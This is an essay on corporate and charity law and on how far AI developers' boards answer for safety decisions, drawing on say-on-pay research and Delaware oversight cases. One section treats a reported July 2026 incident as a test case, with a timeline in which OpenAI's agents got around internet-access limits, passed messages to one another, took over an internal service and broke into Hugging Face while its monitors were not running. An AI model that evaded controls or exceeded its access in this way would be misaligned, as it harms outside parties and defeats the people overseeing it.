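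Shareholders' right to make even these requests is now in doubt. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, approvingly cited a draft article claiming that Delaware shareholders have no inherent right to put advisory proposals to a vote. The next month the SEC said it would stop giving its view on most companies' plans to leave proposals off the ballot. Fisch and colleagues reply that the right to advise directors follows from the right to elect and remove them. They cite *Auer v. Dressler*, a 1954 New York judgment that upheld an advisory resolution partly because the resolution put on notice directors who would soon face re-election.

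Fisch and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument because courts have long accepted advisory resolutions, though Delaware's Supreme Court had not settled the question when they wrote. But their defence gives little support to outsiders who want to advise a charity without members. If the right to advise comes from the right to elect, outsiders who cannot elect the charity's directors have no similar right.

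### How much boards respond

Britain's 2002 reform allowed a fairly simple comparison of pay before and after the votes began. Ferri and Maber (2009), in *Say on Pay Vote and CEO Compensation*, studied a large sample of British companies from 2000 to 2005 and found no change in the level or growth of chief executives' pay, though pay did become more sensitive to poor performance. Ferri (2012), in *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation*, adds that companies on London's junior market, which did not have to hold the votes, showed no similar change.

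The two researchers also compared companies where more than 20% of votes went against the board with similar companies where fewer than 5% did. After the vote, the first group was more likely to drop "rewards for failure", such as generous severance terms or second chances to meet a missed bonus target. Companies in the second group had more often dropped them before the vote, presumably to avoid a protest. Institutional investors had often asked for these specific changes. A board would probably also find it easier to act on safety advice if it were asked to run a test it had skipped than if it were only urged to be cautious.

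Other British studies found weaker effects. In *Shareholder Voting and Directors' Remuneration Report Legislation*, Conyon and Sadler (2010) found little evidence that pay was lower, or differently designed, at companies that had previously faced heavy opposition. Gregory-Smith, Thompson and Wright summarised on the economics site VoxEU their analysis of 4,090 pay resolutions at large British companies between 1998 and 2012. Opposition of up to 10%, counting abstentions, did not restrain pay the following year and may even have encouraged higher awards, which suggests that boards treat a little dissent as normal. Opposition above 10% did restrain pay, mainly for the best-paid chief executives.

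American evidence comes partly from the years before advisory pay votes became compulsory, when shareholders had to request them. *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance* (Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, 2016) examined 250 of these requests, made between 2006 and 2010. It compared requests that narrowly won a majority with those that narrowly lost, because a company where 50.1% vote in favour should otherwise resemble one where 49.9% do. On the day of the meeting, shares rose by 1.8–2.7% more where the request passed. The requests were themselves advisory, so passing one raised the probability that the company would adopt pay votes by only 40–50%. Adjusting for that, the paper estimated that adopting pay votes added about 5% to a company's market value.

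That gain is surprisingly large for a vote the board can ignore, especially since Cuñat and colleagues found no systematic change in the level or structure of pay. They suggest that shareholders were voting on their confidence in the chief executive, who then worked harder to keep it. Profitability did improve over the following year. But activists may have picked companies with unusual room for improvement, and the researchers warn against assuming that the gain would be as large elsewhere.

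Barry (2023), in *Shareholder Voice and Executive Compensation*, estimates how much directors fear losing a vote. In his model, a board that is inclined to overpay sets the chief executive's salary each year, and shareholders then approve or reject it. Neither side knows exactly how able the chief executive is, but both learn from the company's results and from private impressions. A failed vote is unpleasant for both, and Barry adjusted how unpleasant until his simulated companies behaved like the 1,500 large and mid-sized companies in his data for 2011 to 2020. In the real data, unusually many votes end with opposition just short of 30%, which suggests that somebody works to keep it below that level.

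In the best-fitting model, directors act as if a failed vote would cost 2.06% of the company's value, and shareholders act as if it would cost 0.76%. These percentages measure how strongly each side wants to avoid a failed vote, not actual losses. If the model is right, the votes lower pay mainly by deterring boards from proposing too much, so a low failure rate does not prove that the votes are useless. *The Impact of Say-on-Pay on Executive Compensation* also found that American companies cut pay before their first compulsory vote.

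The size of the effect is uncertain. Barry's 2023 drafts put the fall in salaries at 4.4%, while his summary of a later version, *How Much Impact Does Say-on-Pay Have on Executive Compensation?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), puts the fall in total pay at about 6.6%. The estimated gain in company value dropped from 4.6% in his December 2023 draft to 2.4% a year later, so it depends heavily on how he builds the model.

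Barry also simulated a binding vote and found that it worked less well. In the simulation, a company that lost had to keep paying the previous year's salary, even if that no longer made sense, so shareholders hesitated to vote against the board. Safety reviewers whose only power is an outright veto might hesitate for a similar reason. But the result depends on what happens after the board loses, and a veto that only delayed a release by a month would be easier to use.

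Together, the studies suggest that boards respond to advisory votes, but modestly and unevenly. They respond most clearly when many shareholders object or when investors have named the practice they want removed. The evidence for a general fall in pay is much weaker.

### Lawsuits after a lost vote

A few shareholders have sued directors after companies lost advisory votes on executive pay. In 2011, 66% of the votes at Cincinnati Bell went against large awards to executives in a year of falling profits, and a federal judge in Ohio allowed a suit against the directors to proceed. Other courts mostly declined to follow him. Federal judges dismissed similar complaints against the directors of the bank Umpqua and the chipmaker Intersil in 2012, and against those of the drilling company Hercules Offshore in 2013.

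The Intersil judge accepted that a lost vote could count as evidence against directors. But courts presume that directors acted properly, and the vote alone could not overcome that presumption. Directors are allowed to disagree with their shareholders about pay, so a plaintiff also has to show something wrong with how the directors reached their decision. The fear of being sued therefore explains little of the response that economists have measured.

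### Why directors respond anyway

Directors may simply learn something from a vote that they did not know. Denis, Jochem and Rajamani (2017) found that companies reduced their chief executives' pay after weak votes at the companies they used as benchmarks for pay. Nobody had voted against these boards, so they seem to have learned from those companies' results, though they may also have worried about facing a weak vote themselves. In another simulation, Barry gave one large shareholder an advisory seat on the board, so that the shareholder and the directors could share what they knew before the board set pay. On average, fewer votes failed, pay fell and the company became more valuable. This result supports consulting safety reviewers before a decision instead of asking them to judge it afterwards, although it comes only from a simulation.

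Embarrassment probably matters too. Directors who sat on a company's pay committee during a failed vote were about 2 percentage points more likely to lose a seat on another company's board. From 2017, Britain's investment managers published a register of companies where more than 20% of votes went against the board. They have now stopped updating it because the government asked them to, according to IPE. The country's governance code still asks these companies to explain how they will consult shareholders.

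Boards may also respond to a failed vote because of what shareholders might do next. Barry found that members of the pay committee were about 20% more likely to leave the board after a failed vote than after a successful one, and that the share of chief executives leaving rose from about 9% to 12%. He controlled for the company's performance, but a failed vote may still be a symptom of wider discontent that would have forced these people out anyway. Shareholders can also sell their shares, and none of these studies isolates the effect of that threat.

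Barry's 2.06% figure reflects the combined effect of all these reasons for wanting to avoid a failed vote. We therefore cannot tell from the research how much of directors' responsiveness would remain if shareholders could no longer replace them or sell their shares.

### Taking the shareholders away

At the OpenAI Foundation, advice could still inform the directors if the advisers knew something the directors did not. It could also embarrass them before scientists, officials and people they hoped to recruit. But outsiders would have no votes or shares in the charity to use if the directors ignored a protest. Some investors might sell their shares in OpenAI's company, but they would be more likely to sell over lost profits than over a dangerous release.

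Barry found that after a failed vote, pay fell less at companies where more of the directors had joined during the current chief executive's tenure. Directors seem to heed outsiders less when they owe their seats to the person under criticism. The problem may be worse on boards whose directors elect one another, since all the boards in Barry's study still had to face shareholders' votes.

Anthropic has public shareholders, but they are not much better placed to hold its board accountable. Now that the company is listed, it will have to hold votes on pay. Many public investors could vote against the pay, but the founders' majority could still approve it.

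### Who could vote instead

Nobody seems to have measured the effects of an advisory vote on an AI safety decision, so any comparison of possible voters is a loose inference from votes on executives' pay. Companies publish that pay every year, investors can compare it with pay at rival firms, and a board can correct a mistake the following year. But the evidence on a model's safety is technical and often secret, and some of the harm from a mistake may be irreversible.

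Some employees know more than any other voters would, because they run the safety tests or see what models do inside the company, although many of their colleagues would know little more than an attentive outsider. A secret ballot would let employees object without revealing their names, which matters after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. If the board ignored them, they could resign together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. But OpenAI's staff made that threat to get the chief executive reinstated, and employees who own shares profit from a successful release, so a staff vote might endorse a release that the safety team opposed. Publishing the safety team's result separately would at least reveal the disagreement.

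A charity could admit members and ask for their advice. The National Trust, a British conservation charity, has millions of members. In October 2021 they voted to ask it to ban trail hunting on its land. In trail hunting, hounds are supposed to follow a scent laid in advance. The vote was advisory, but the trustees stopped licensing the hunts the next month, citing the vote as one of several reasons. National Trust members also have leverage because they pay annual fees and elect half of the council that appoints the trustees. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could create members with only a right to advise, but those members would have neither form of leverage. They would also know little about model safety unless the charity selected them for expertise, in which case the board would be choosing its own critics. An open membership would attract enthusiasts, rivals and customers, so a majority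 vote would be hard to interpret.

Donors look like the least promising of the possible electorates. They have a simpler remedy than voting, which is to stop giving. That might worry a small charity that has to raise its budget every year, but the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is so valuable that few donors could put pressure on it by withholding a gift. Donors also don't learn how to interpret a test for dangerous capabilities by giving money.

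A citizens' panel, picked at random and briefed over several meetings, would start with even less expertise. It could still give useful advice on questions that are not purely technical, such as how much risk the public should have to bear for a better medical assistant. Its weakness is that it disbands when the meetings end. In 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens drew up climate policies that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". When his government diluted or dropped many of them, the citizens could do little more than publicly give it poor marks. Macron still had an election ahead of him, but a panel advising a board that elects itself would have to rely almost entirely on publicity.

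A trust that appoints directors comes closest to doing what shareholders do after a failed vote. If Anthropic's directors ignored a warning from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trustees could replace a majority of them. But the trustees come from fields such as health and central banking, so they would need help from specialists to judge a model. They might also be reluctant to use their power. Barry describes shareholders as reluctant to fail a pay vote, and he cites a British survey in which more than 70% of institutional investors thought chief executives were overpaid, even though pay votes there usually pass easily. A handful of trustees who work closely with a company's leaders could easily be reluctant too, and Anthropic's trustees left one of the board seats they fill empty for months.

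Anthropic could partly make up for the trustees' lack of information by giving them the results of a secret ballot of staff before each major release, ideally with the safety team's votes counted separately. It could probably do this without changing its charter. OpenAI could hold the same kind of ballot, but nobody outside the Foundation's board could replace directors who ignored the result.

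## How courts review a board's safety decisions

Directors who don't fear losing their seats may still fear a lawsuit. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a shareholder can sue them on the corporation's behalf for breaching their fiduciary duties, and a judge of the state's Court of Chancery decides the case without a jury. The court has heard such cases over contaminated ice cream, faulty aircraft and a deadly mine explosion. But Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee the risks of AI. Any prediction about such a claim has to be based on the older cases, which mostly favour directors.

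### From a bad decision to bad faith

Suppose a developer's directors release a model despite safety staff's request for another month of testing, and criminals use it to rob thousands of bank customers. If a shareholder sues the directors, the judge starts from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors with no personal stake in a decision made it in good faith and on adequate information. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) traces the rule to a 1924 Delaware judgment. Unless the shareholder rebuts the presumption, the judge will not ask whether releasing the model was wise. Investors generally want directors to take risks, and a judge who already knows that a risk went wrong is badly placed to say whether it was worth taking.

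The shareholder could try to defeat the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest. This works well when directors sell something to their own company, but less well for a model release, because directors who own stock profit from a successful release just as other shareholders do. Courts usually treat that shared interest as a reason to trust the directors.

A plaintiff could also argue that the directors breached their duty of care by not informing themselves properly. This would require proving gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means conduct close to recklessness, as the Chancery judge Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Directors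 might be grossly negligent if they released a model without asking whether anybody had tested it, but almost certainly not if they read a summary of the tests, heard the safety staff's objection and disagreed with it.

Even if the shareholder proved gross negligence, she would probably recover nothing. After *Van Gorkom* frightened directors and their insurers, Delaware's legislature passed section 102(b)(7), which lets a corporation's charter exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. Lawyers call this exculpation, and Delaware companies routinely include such a clause, according to Meson, a corporate lawyer who wrote about AI for the blog The D&O Diary. The clause cannot protect directors who were disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. It also doesn't stop a judge from ordering a board to act, for example by withdrawing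 a model, but such an order would come too late for the bank customers.

That leaves bad faith. Directors who neglect their duties act in bad faith only if they know they are doing so, so extreme carelessness alone is not enough. Robert Rhee, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, lists four forms of corporate bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowingly breaking the law, failing in the duty of oversight, and wasting the company's assets. Safety cases mostly concern oversight and occasionally a knowing breach of the law.

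The shareholder also has to make much of her case before she can question anyone under oath. Because the claim belongs to the corporation, she must first ask the directors to bring it, or give specific reasons why they could not consider the request impartially. Usually she argues that most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. If the judge rejects her reasons, the case ends. Until the judge rules, she has only public information and whatever company records she obtained through her right of inspection, which since 2025 has covered mainly formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

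### No system, or ignored warnings

Oversight claims are also known as Caremark claims, after Caremark International, a health-care company that pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who sent it patients. It paid about $250 million. Shareholders accused the directors, who had not approved the payments to doctors, of failing to supervise the people who made them. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they learn of legal problems. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Ervine (2026) recalls this remark in *Duty of Oversight*, a post about the latest Boeing ruling.

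The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* and described two ways for directors to fail. They can set up no system for learning about risks, which exposes them to what might be called a no-system claim, or they can have a system but consciously ignore its warnings, which exposes them to a red-flag claim.

The directors in *Stone* won because their bank, AmSouth, had a reasonable system for catching employees' failures to report suspicious transactions, even though it had paid $50 million over such failures. The judgment still helped later plaintiffs because the court treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. An exculpation clause does not cover disloyalty, so a director who loses an oversight claim can owe damages personally.

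Few plaintiffs got past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream, and a listeria outbreak at the company killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no process for managers to report to it about food safety. As Meson recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because of these gaps, although the shareholders had not shown that the directors received and ignored a specific warning. Food safety was "mission critical" to the company, so the directors could not leave it to managers to decide what to tell them.

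A company whose only important product is an AI model could hardly argue that model safety matters less to it than food safety did to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Google could make that argument, since AI is one of its many businesses. But according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, courts have given no clear test for what is mission-critical, and they have applied the label to one important operation within a larger company.

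Boeing's directors were in much the same position as Blue Bell's when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed a suit against the directors to proceed. They settled for $237.5 million, which Ervine describes as one of the largest settlements in a derivative suit. The money went to Boeing, which also agreed to create a safety committee of independent directors, require regular safety reports, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and separate the roles of chair and chief executive.

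### Boeing's second suit

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had taken out four bolts during a repair and not put them back. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Three public pension funds that owned Boeing stock sued its directors and officers.

This time the board could show the court that it had met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety each time, and that its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The pension funds filled 95 pages with reports that the directors had received about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from a supplier, debris left inside aircraft and poor record-keeping, and called nearly all of them red flags. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Zurn, who had also handled the earlier suit, agreed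 and dismissed the case on 13 August 2026.

Under her ruling, a warning counts as a red flag only if it told the directors that the company was breaking the law or heading for a serious loss, and if the need to act was so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. The warning must also describe a problem similar to the harm that followed. Reports about debris did not count because the debris had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Many other warnings did not count because they described ordinary difficulties of building aircraft, or problems that managers were already trying to fix.

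The ruling is hardest to accept on false certifications. Managers told the board in 2022 that factory workers were wrongly recording required steps as complete. In 2023 they reported that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn still saw no red flag, because the managers had studied the causes, retrained staff and kept trying. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aircraft makers, identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules.

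In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden suggest that the ruling may have narrowed the grounds for holding directors and officers liable. The difference between the two Boeing boards may explain the result just as well, since the first had no safety committee and the second had an active one. The settlement of the first suit had required that committee, and its meetings helped defeat the second suit. For safety, this was a partial success at best, because the first lawsuit gave Boeing a better-informed board but the panel still blew off the plane.

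### Breaking the law on purpose, and the duties of officers

Directors may not break the law, even when doing so is profitable. For example, a developer's directors breach their duty of loyalty to the company if they knowingly skip a legally required safety test, even if skipping it brings in $1 billion of early sales and costs only a $1 million fine. The leading safety case is *Massey Energy* (2011), which followed an explosion that killed 29 coal miners. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive, who dominated the board, had knowingly flouted mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs, and a judge found the allegation plausible. Another company then bought Massey, and in 2017 the court dismissed the shareholders' claims.

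In the second Boeing suit, the pension funds similarly argued that the board had approved production schedules that the company could not meet safely and legally. Zurn rejected this because the schedules broke no law and Boeing had delayed them when problems arose. She would probably treat a developer's launch date the same way. A rushed schedule shows bad faith only if the directors knew that meeting it required breaking the law.

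Officers owe these duties too. In 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against the former head of human resources at McDonald's, ruling that officers must watch for problems within their own areas. At an AI developer, the heads of security and safety will usually see a warning long before the directors do. Officers also have less protection than directors. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies shield senior officers from liability for carelessness, but not in derivative suits, so a shareholder who can prove an officer's gross negligence need not prove bad faith. But the directors normally decide whether the corporation sues its own officers. For that reason, the claims against thirteen Boeing officers failed when those against the directors did.

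Since nearly all of these cases end in dismissal or settlement, judges have seldom heard witnesses explain what directors knew. One case that did reach trial was brought by Meta's shareholders, who claimed $8 billion from directors and officers for letting Facebook violate a 2012 privacy order, a violation for which the company was fined $5 billion. The trial opened on 16 July 2025. According to Yehonatan Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim involving a public company's directors. The parties settled the next day, before Mark Zuckerberg testified, so the court never ruled on what Meta's directors should have done.

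### Where no law forbids the release

Caremark, Blue Bell, Boeing and Meta were all subject to specific legal rules, on payments to doctors, food hygiene, aircraft manufacturing and privacy respectively. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors to such rules than to second-guess their handling of business risk. Zurn quotes an earlier judgment: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A judge can decide whether directors ignored a regulatory breach without deciding how much risk a company should take. If shareholders could sue over any risk that turned out badly, every failed product might lead to a suit. Partly for this reason, the court in 2009 dismissed claims against Citigroup's directors over the bank's heavy losses on subprime mortgages.

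The SolarWinds case is probably the closest to an AI case. Hackers got into the company's software and used it to reach its customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders accused the directors of neglecting cybersecurity. In 2022 the court accepted that the harm was severe and that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company of that kind. But the judge dismissed the claim because no law had required the board to take particular precautions, and how much to spend on keeping criminals out was a business question. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

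Few American laws prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose directors learn from their own tests that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, estimate a 1% chance of such misuse, and release it because they expect enormous revenue. They have taken an appalling risk with other people's lives, but if they broke no law, a Delaware court might well treat the release as a business judgment. A careful record of their estimate would help protect them from liability.

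A plaintiff could reply that AI may present the extreme case the SolarWinds judge imagined, as the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics suggests. That seems right for a risk of mass death, but the plaintiff would be asking a court to recognize such a case for the first time.

A developer's own promises may also turn a business risk into a legal one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, points out that a California law penalises developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Directors who knowingly ignored such a failure would be ignoring a breach of the law. But developers write these frameworks themselves and can write them narrowly. According to the coalition, the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy the law mainly covers models it deploys outside the company, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers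 models it uses internally.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, that directors cannot dismiss such a verdict as ordinary business risk and must therefore monitor the safety of AI products. Petrin (2026) also expects harm to outsiders to produce claims against directors and officers. Gadinis's argument is appealing, but it goes further than the existing cases. A verdict makes a company pay compensation but does not necessarily bar it from selling the product, and nearly every manufacturer faces product liability suits. If each suit created a compliance duty, the distinction Delaware's judges have drawn between legal compliance and business risk would largely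 disappear.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test case for both kinds of oversight claim. Suppose OpenAI were an ordinary Delaware corporation, its safety committee belonged to its own board, and a shareholder sued the directors. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives an unusually full record of the warnings.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
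|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get around limits on internet access; began leaving one another messages | OpenAI records no response |
| By 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
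| 4–6 July | Crashed the service through heavy use | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and added restrictions |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–20 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July |

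OpenAI has also acknowledged, as Not For Private Gain notes, that the automated monitors it uses to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour did not run on the tests in question. OpenAI says the monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

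The no-system claim would probably fail. Blue Bell's directors had no committee for food safety, while OpenAI has a safety committee with real powers, which it has used. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The shareholder could reply that this system dealt with releases and neglected what models did inside the company. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. In August the company said it would add to its incident response plan a procedure for reporting misaligned behaviour up the chain, which suggests that it lacked an adequate one before. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, had its own staff to help supervise the company. A judge might well find these gaps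 careless. But the directors in *Stone v. Ritter* won even though their system had failed, and OpenAI's directors could argue that their case is similar.

The red-flag claim begins with stronger facts than the one in the Boeing case, because the warnings closely resembled the eventual harm. Agents evaded limits on internet access in May and again in July. In May, some were already using Hugging Face credentials they had found online, although OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the most serious of that activity to the July attack. Staff discovered the takeover of the internal service only six days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

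The shareholder would then have to show that someone consciously ignored the warnings. On 5 July OpenAI's staff took the service offline within hours of discovering the takeover, and by the next day they had restricted what agents could do and told the software's maker about the flaw. Restarting the tests on 7 July looks hasty, but Delaware judges distinguish sharply between a poor response and a deliberate failure to respond. The advice of 27 June not to stop the test is more damaging, although it came from on-call staff, and a plaintiff cannot assume that directors knew what they knew.

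Almost nothing is public about what the board was told. OpenAI says that in early July even the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents were running a message board, or why it mattered. If so, the directors probably had not heard of it either. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable, but says nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI told the safety committee about the earlier failures.

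METR's investigation does not settle the matter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' conduct, not the directors'. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the period studied as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 July. On either account, the investigation did not cover the warnings in May.

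A shareholder would therefore begin by asking to inspect minutes and board papers. If these contained nothing about the risks of internal testing, her no-system claim would look stronger. If they showed that managers had reported the takeover and the directors had approved the restart after hearing about the new restrictions, the business judgment rule would probably protect the directors, even though the restart went badly. The directors' position would be weakest if the papers included a report from late May or June warning that agents were escaping their controls, and later minutes recorded no questions and no action.

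Even that might not be enough, because the directors could argue that the warnings concerned a business risk rather than a legal violation, since until July the agents had mostly attacked OpenAI's own systems. A person who deliberately breaks into someone else's computers commits a crime, but courts have not settled whether a company does when its software breaks in against the company's wishes. The shareholder would also have to show that the corporation suffered a loss, and Hugging Face's losses would count only if OpenAI had to pay for them.

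An officer who approved the restart might be more exposed to liability than any director, because gross negligence would be enough to hold the officer liable. OpenAI's account of the restart does not identify who made the decision. The directors could also decide not to sue that officer, unless most of them faced serious liability themselves.

On the public record, an ordinary shareholder would probably lose. The directors would have a weaker defense if something similar happened after July 2026, because they now know that agents can escape and that several of the company's controls failed. Boeing's directors were in a similar position after the first 737 MAX crash, when they knew that something was wrong with the plane.

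### Judging how a board made its policy

Gadinis thinks courts should be able to require directors to do more than avoid bad faith. In Fortune in May 2026, he proposed a "social business judgment standard", under which judges would examine how a company makes and carries out its safety policy without deciding whether the policy is right. The company would have to set its policy through a structured and transparent process, with documented expert advice, named decision-makers and stated reasons. It would have to make specific senior officers responsible for acting when a model crosses a danger threshold. It would also have to audit its own compliance and report the results to a board committee independent and expert enough to act on them.

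Under this standard, a judge reviewing the events of July 2026 could ask who had the authority to restart the tests, what rule they followed, which experts they consulted and when a board committee heard about the restart. The judge could ask this even if every director had acted in good faith and no law had forbidden the tests. Current doctrine gives courts almost no way to review such a decision.

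Gadinis argues that courts already do something similar when they ask whether a board took its job seriously in selling a company or dismissing a chief executive. Sales are easier to review, however, because judges can compare the price with rival bids and valuations and draw on decades of earlier cases. They would have no similar benchmarks or precedents for a policy on when to stop testing a model. Gadinis also does not say what directors would owe if they fell short. Exculpation clauses already excuse directors from paying for a careless process, so his standard would need either a change in the law or a remedy other than damages, such as an order to redo the policy properly.

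A more troubling objection is that his standard would reward paperwork. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, already advises boards to record, as events unfold, how actively they dealt with the risks that managers reported. Ervine adds that well-kept records may persuade plaintiffs' lawyers not to sue. A developer's board could commission an expert review, record a thoughtful discussion and then release the model as it had always intended. Managers might also soften their reports, because a plaintiff could later cite a blunt warning as a red flag.

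Records have some value because an engineer's written objection is harder to conceal than a spoken one, and when directors must give reasons, others can check those reasons. But the false certifications at Boeing show that an effort can be documented without achieving much. Courts could reduce this problem by also asking whether directors checked that the promised fixes had worked. Boeing's board would have had to explain why it accepted repeated reports without meaningful improvement. OpenAI's board would have to explain what evidence, if any, it saw that the tests were safe to restart after two days. Judges could assess those explanations without knowing how to build an aircraft or a language model.

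## How directors' duties change when a company serves a purpose

Boeing and Blue Bell existed to make money, so courts judged their directors largely by the harm they had done to the business. The OpenAI Foundation exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI describes AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Foundation's directors owe the same basic duties of care and loyalty as Boeing's, but they owe them to a purpose. This removes some of the obstacles that a plaintiff suing over a careless safety decision would face in an ordinary company, but it creates new ones.

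### What a charity's directors owe

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purposes (*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review). Under OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's directors owe duties to the charity, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", and must act to further the mission. Since the mission concerns all of humanity, the beneficiaries are presumably everyone.

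Courts have had to decide how strict these duties are. A charity's assets resemble property held in trust, and trustees face stricter rules than company directors. Trustees can be liable for ordinary carelessness, and they generally may not do business with the trust, even on fair terms. Company directors are usually liable only for gross negligence, and they may do business with their company if they disclose their interest and the terms are fair.

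The leading case on the choice between these standards is *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), which concerned Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington. Patients accused the hospital's trustees of conspiring to enrich banks to which several trustees had ties. The hospital kept large sums at those banks in accounts that paid little or no interest, and the two committees that should have supervised its finances had not met for more than a decade. Judge Gerhard Gesell found no conspiracy. He applied the corporate standard because running a large charity is much like running a company, but held that the trustees had breached even this standard by failing to supervise the hospital's money. They paid no damages and kept their seats. Gesell ordered them to adopt a written investment policy and disclose their ties to banks, and required new trustees to read his opinion.

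Delaware's Supreme Court also chose the corporate standard in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a family's dispute over its charitable foundation. The foundation had swapped a large block of shares with Alleghany, a company whose chairman also ran the foundation. The court upheld the swap and said judges should not second-guess a charity's valid decisions any more than a company's. But it added that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets, and that an act that plainly threatens those goals is beyond the charity's powers. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* used very similar language to argue that OpenAI's charity could not lawfully give up control of the business.

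A charity's directors can pursue its purpose badly without much legal risk, but they may not abandon it. Courts are better at recognising abandonment than poor performance. In 1999 a New York judge refused to let the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital sell its buildings and spend the proceeds on clinics, partly because its directors owed obedience to its existing mission. Abandonment is harder to recognise when an AI charity lets its company release a risky model than when a hospital closes, because the AI charity still appears to be pursuing its mission and its directors will say that it is.

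Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a real trust, but its trustees may not be held to the stricter standard. Delaware allows a trust agreement to relax nearly all of a trustee's duties, although the agreement cannot excuse wilful misconduct. The trustees' legal risk therefore depends mostly on how Anthropic's lawyers wrote the agreement.

### Directors who had to pay

The Lemington Home for the Aged, a nonprofit nursing home in Pittsburgh, went bankrupt in 2005. Its directors knew that the administrator had been working part-time on a full salary, although state law required a full-time one. The chief financial officer had stopped keeping proper accounts and had not billed Medicare for months, which left at least $500,000 uncollected. State inspectors had repeatedly criticised residents' care. The directors kept both officers in their jobs. They also voted to close the home months before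 they filed for bankruptcy, and its debts grew in the meantime.

A committee of the home's creditors sued on its behalf. In 2013 a jury held fifteen of the seventeen defendants, most of them directors, jointly liable for $2.25 million. It added punitive damages of $1 million against the financial officer, $750,000 against the administrator and $350,000 against each of five directors. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the $2.25 million and the punitive damages against the officers, but overturned those against the directors because the evidence did not show that their conduct had been outrageous.

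Lemington shows that a charity's directors can be personally liable for neglect even if they stole nothing. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety committee that kept the head of safety in place despite knowing that person had stopped doing the job. But the creditors in Lemington had advantages that few plaintiffs against an AI charity would share. The directors had tolerated a clear breach of state law, the losses were measurable in dollars, and the bankruptcy had given control of the claim to people with a strong motive to collect. The damages covered the home's financial losses but did not compensate residents who had received poor care.

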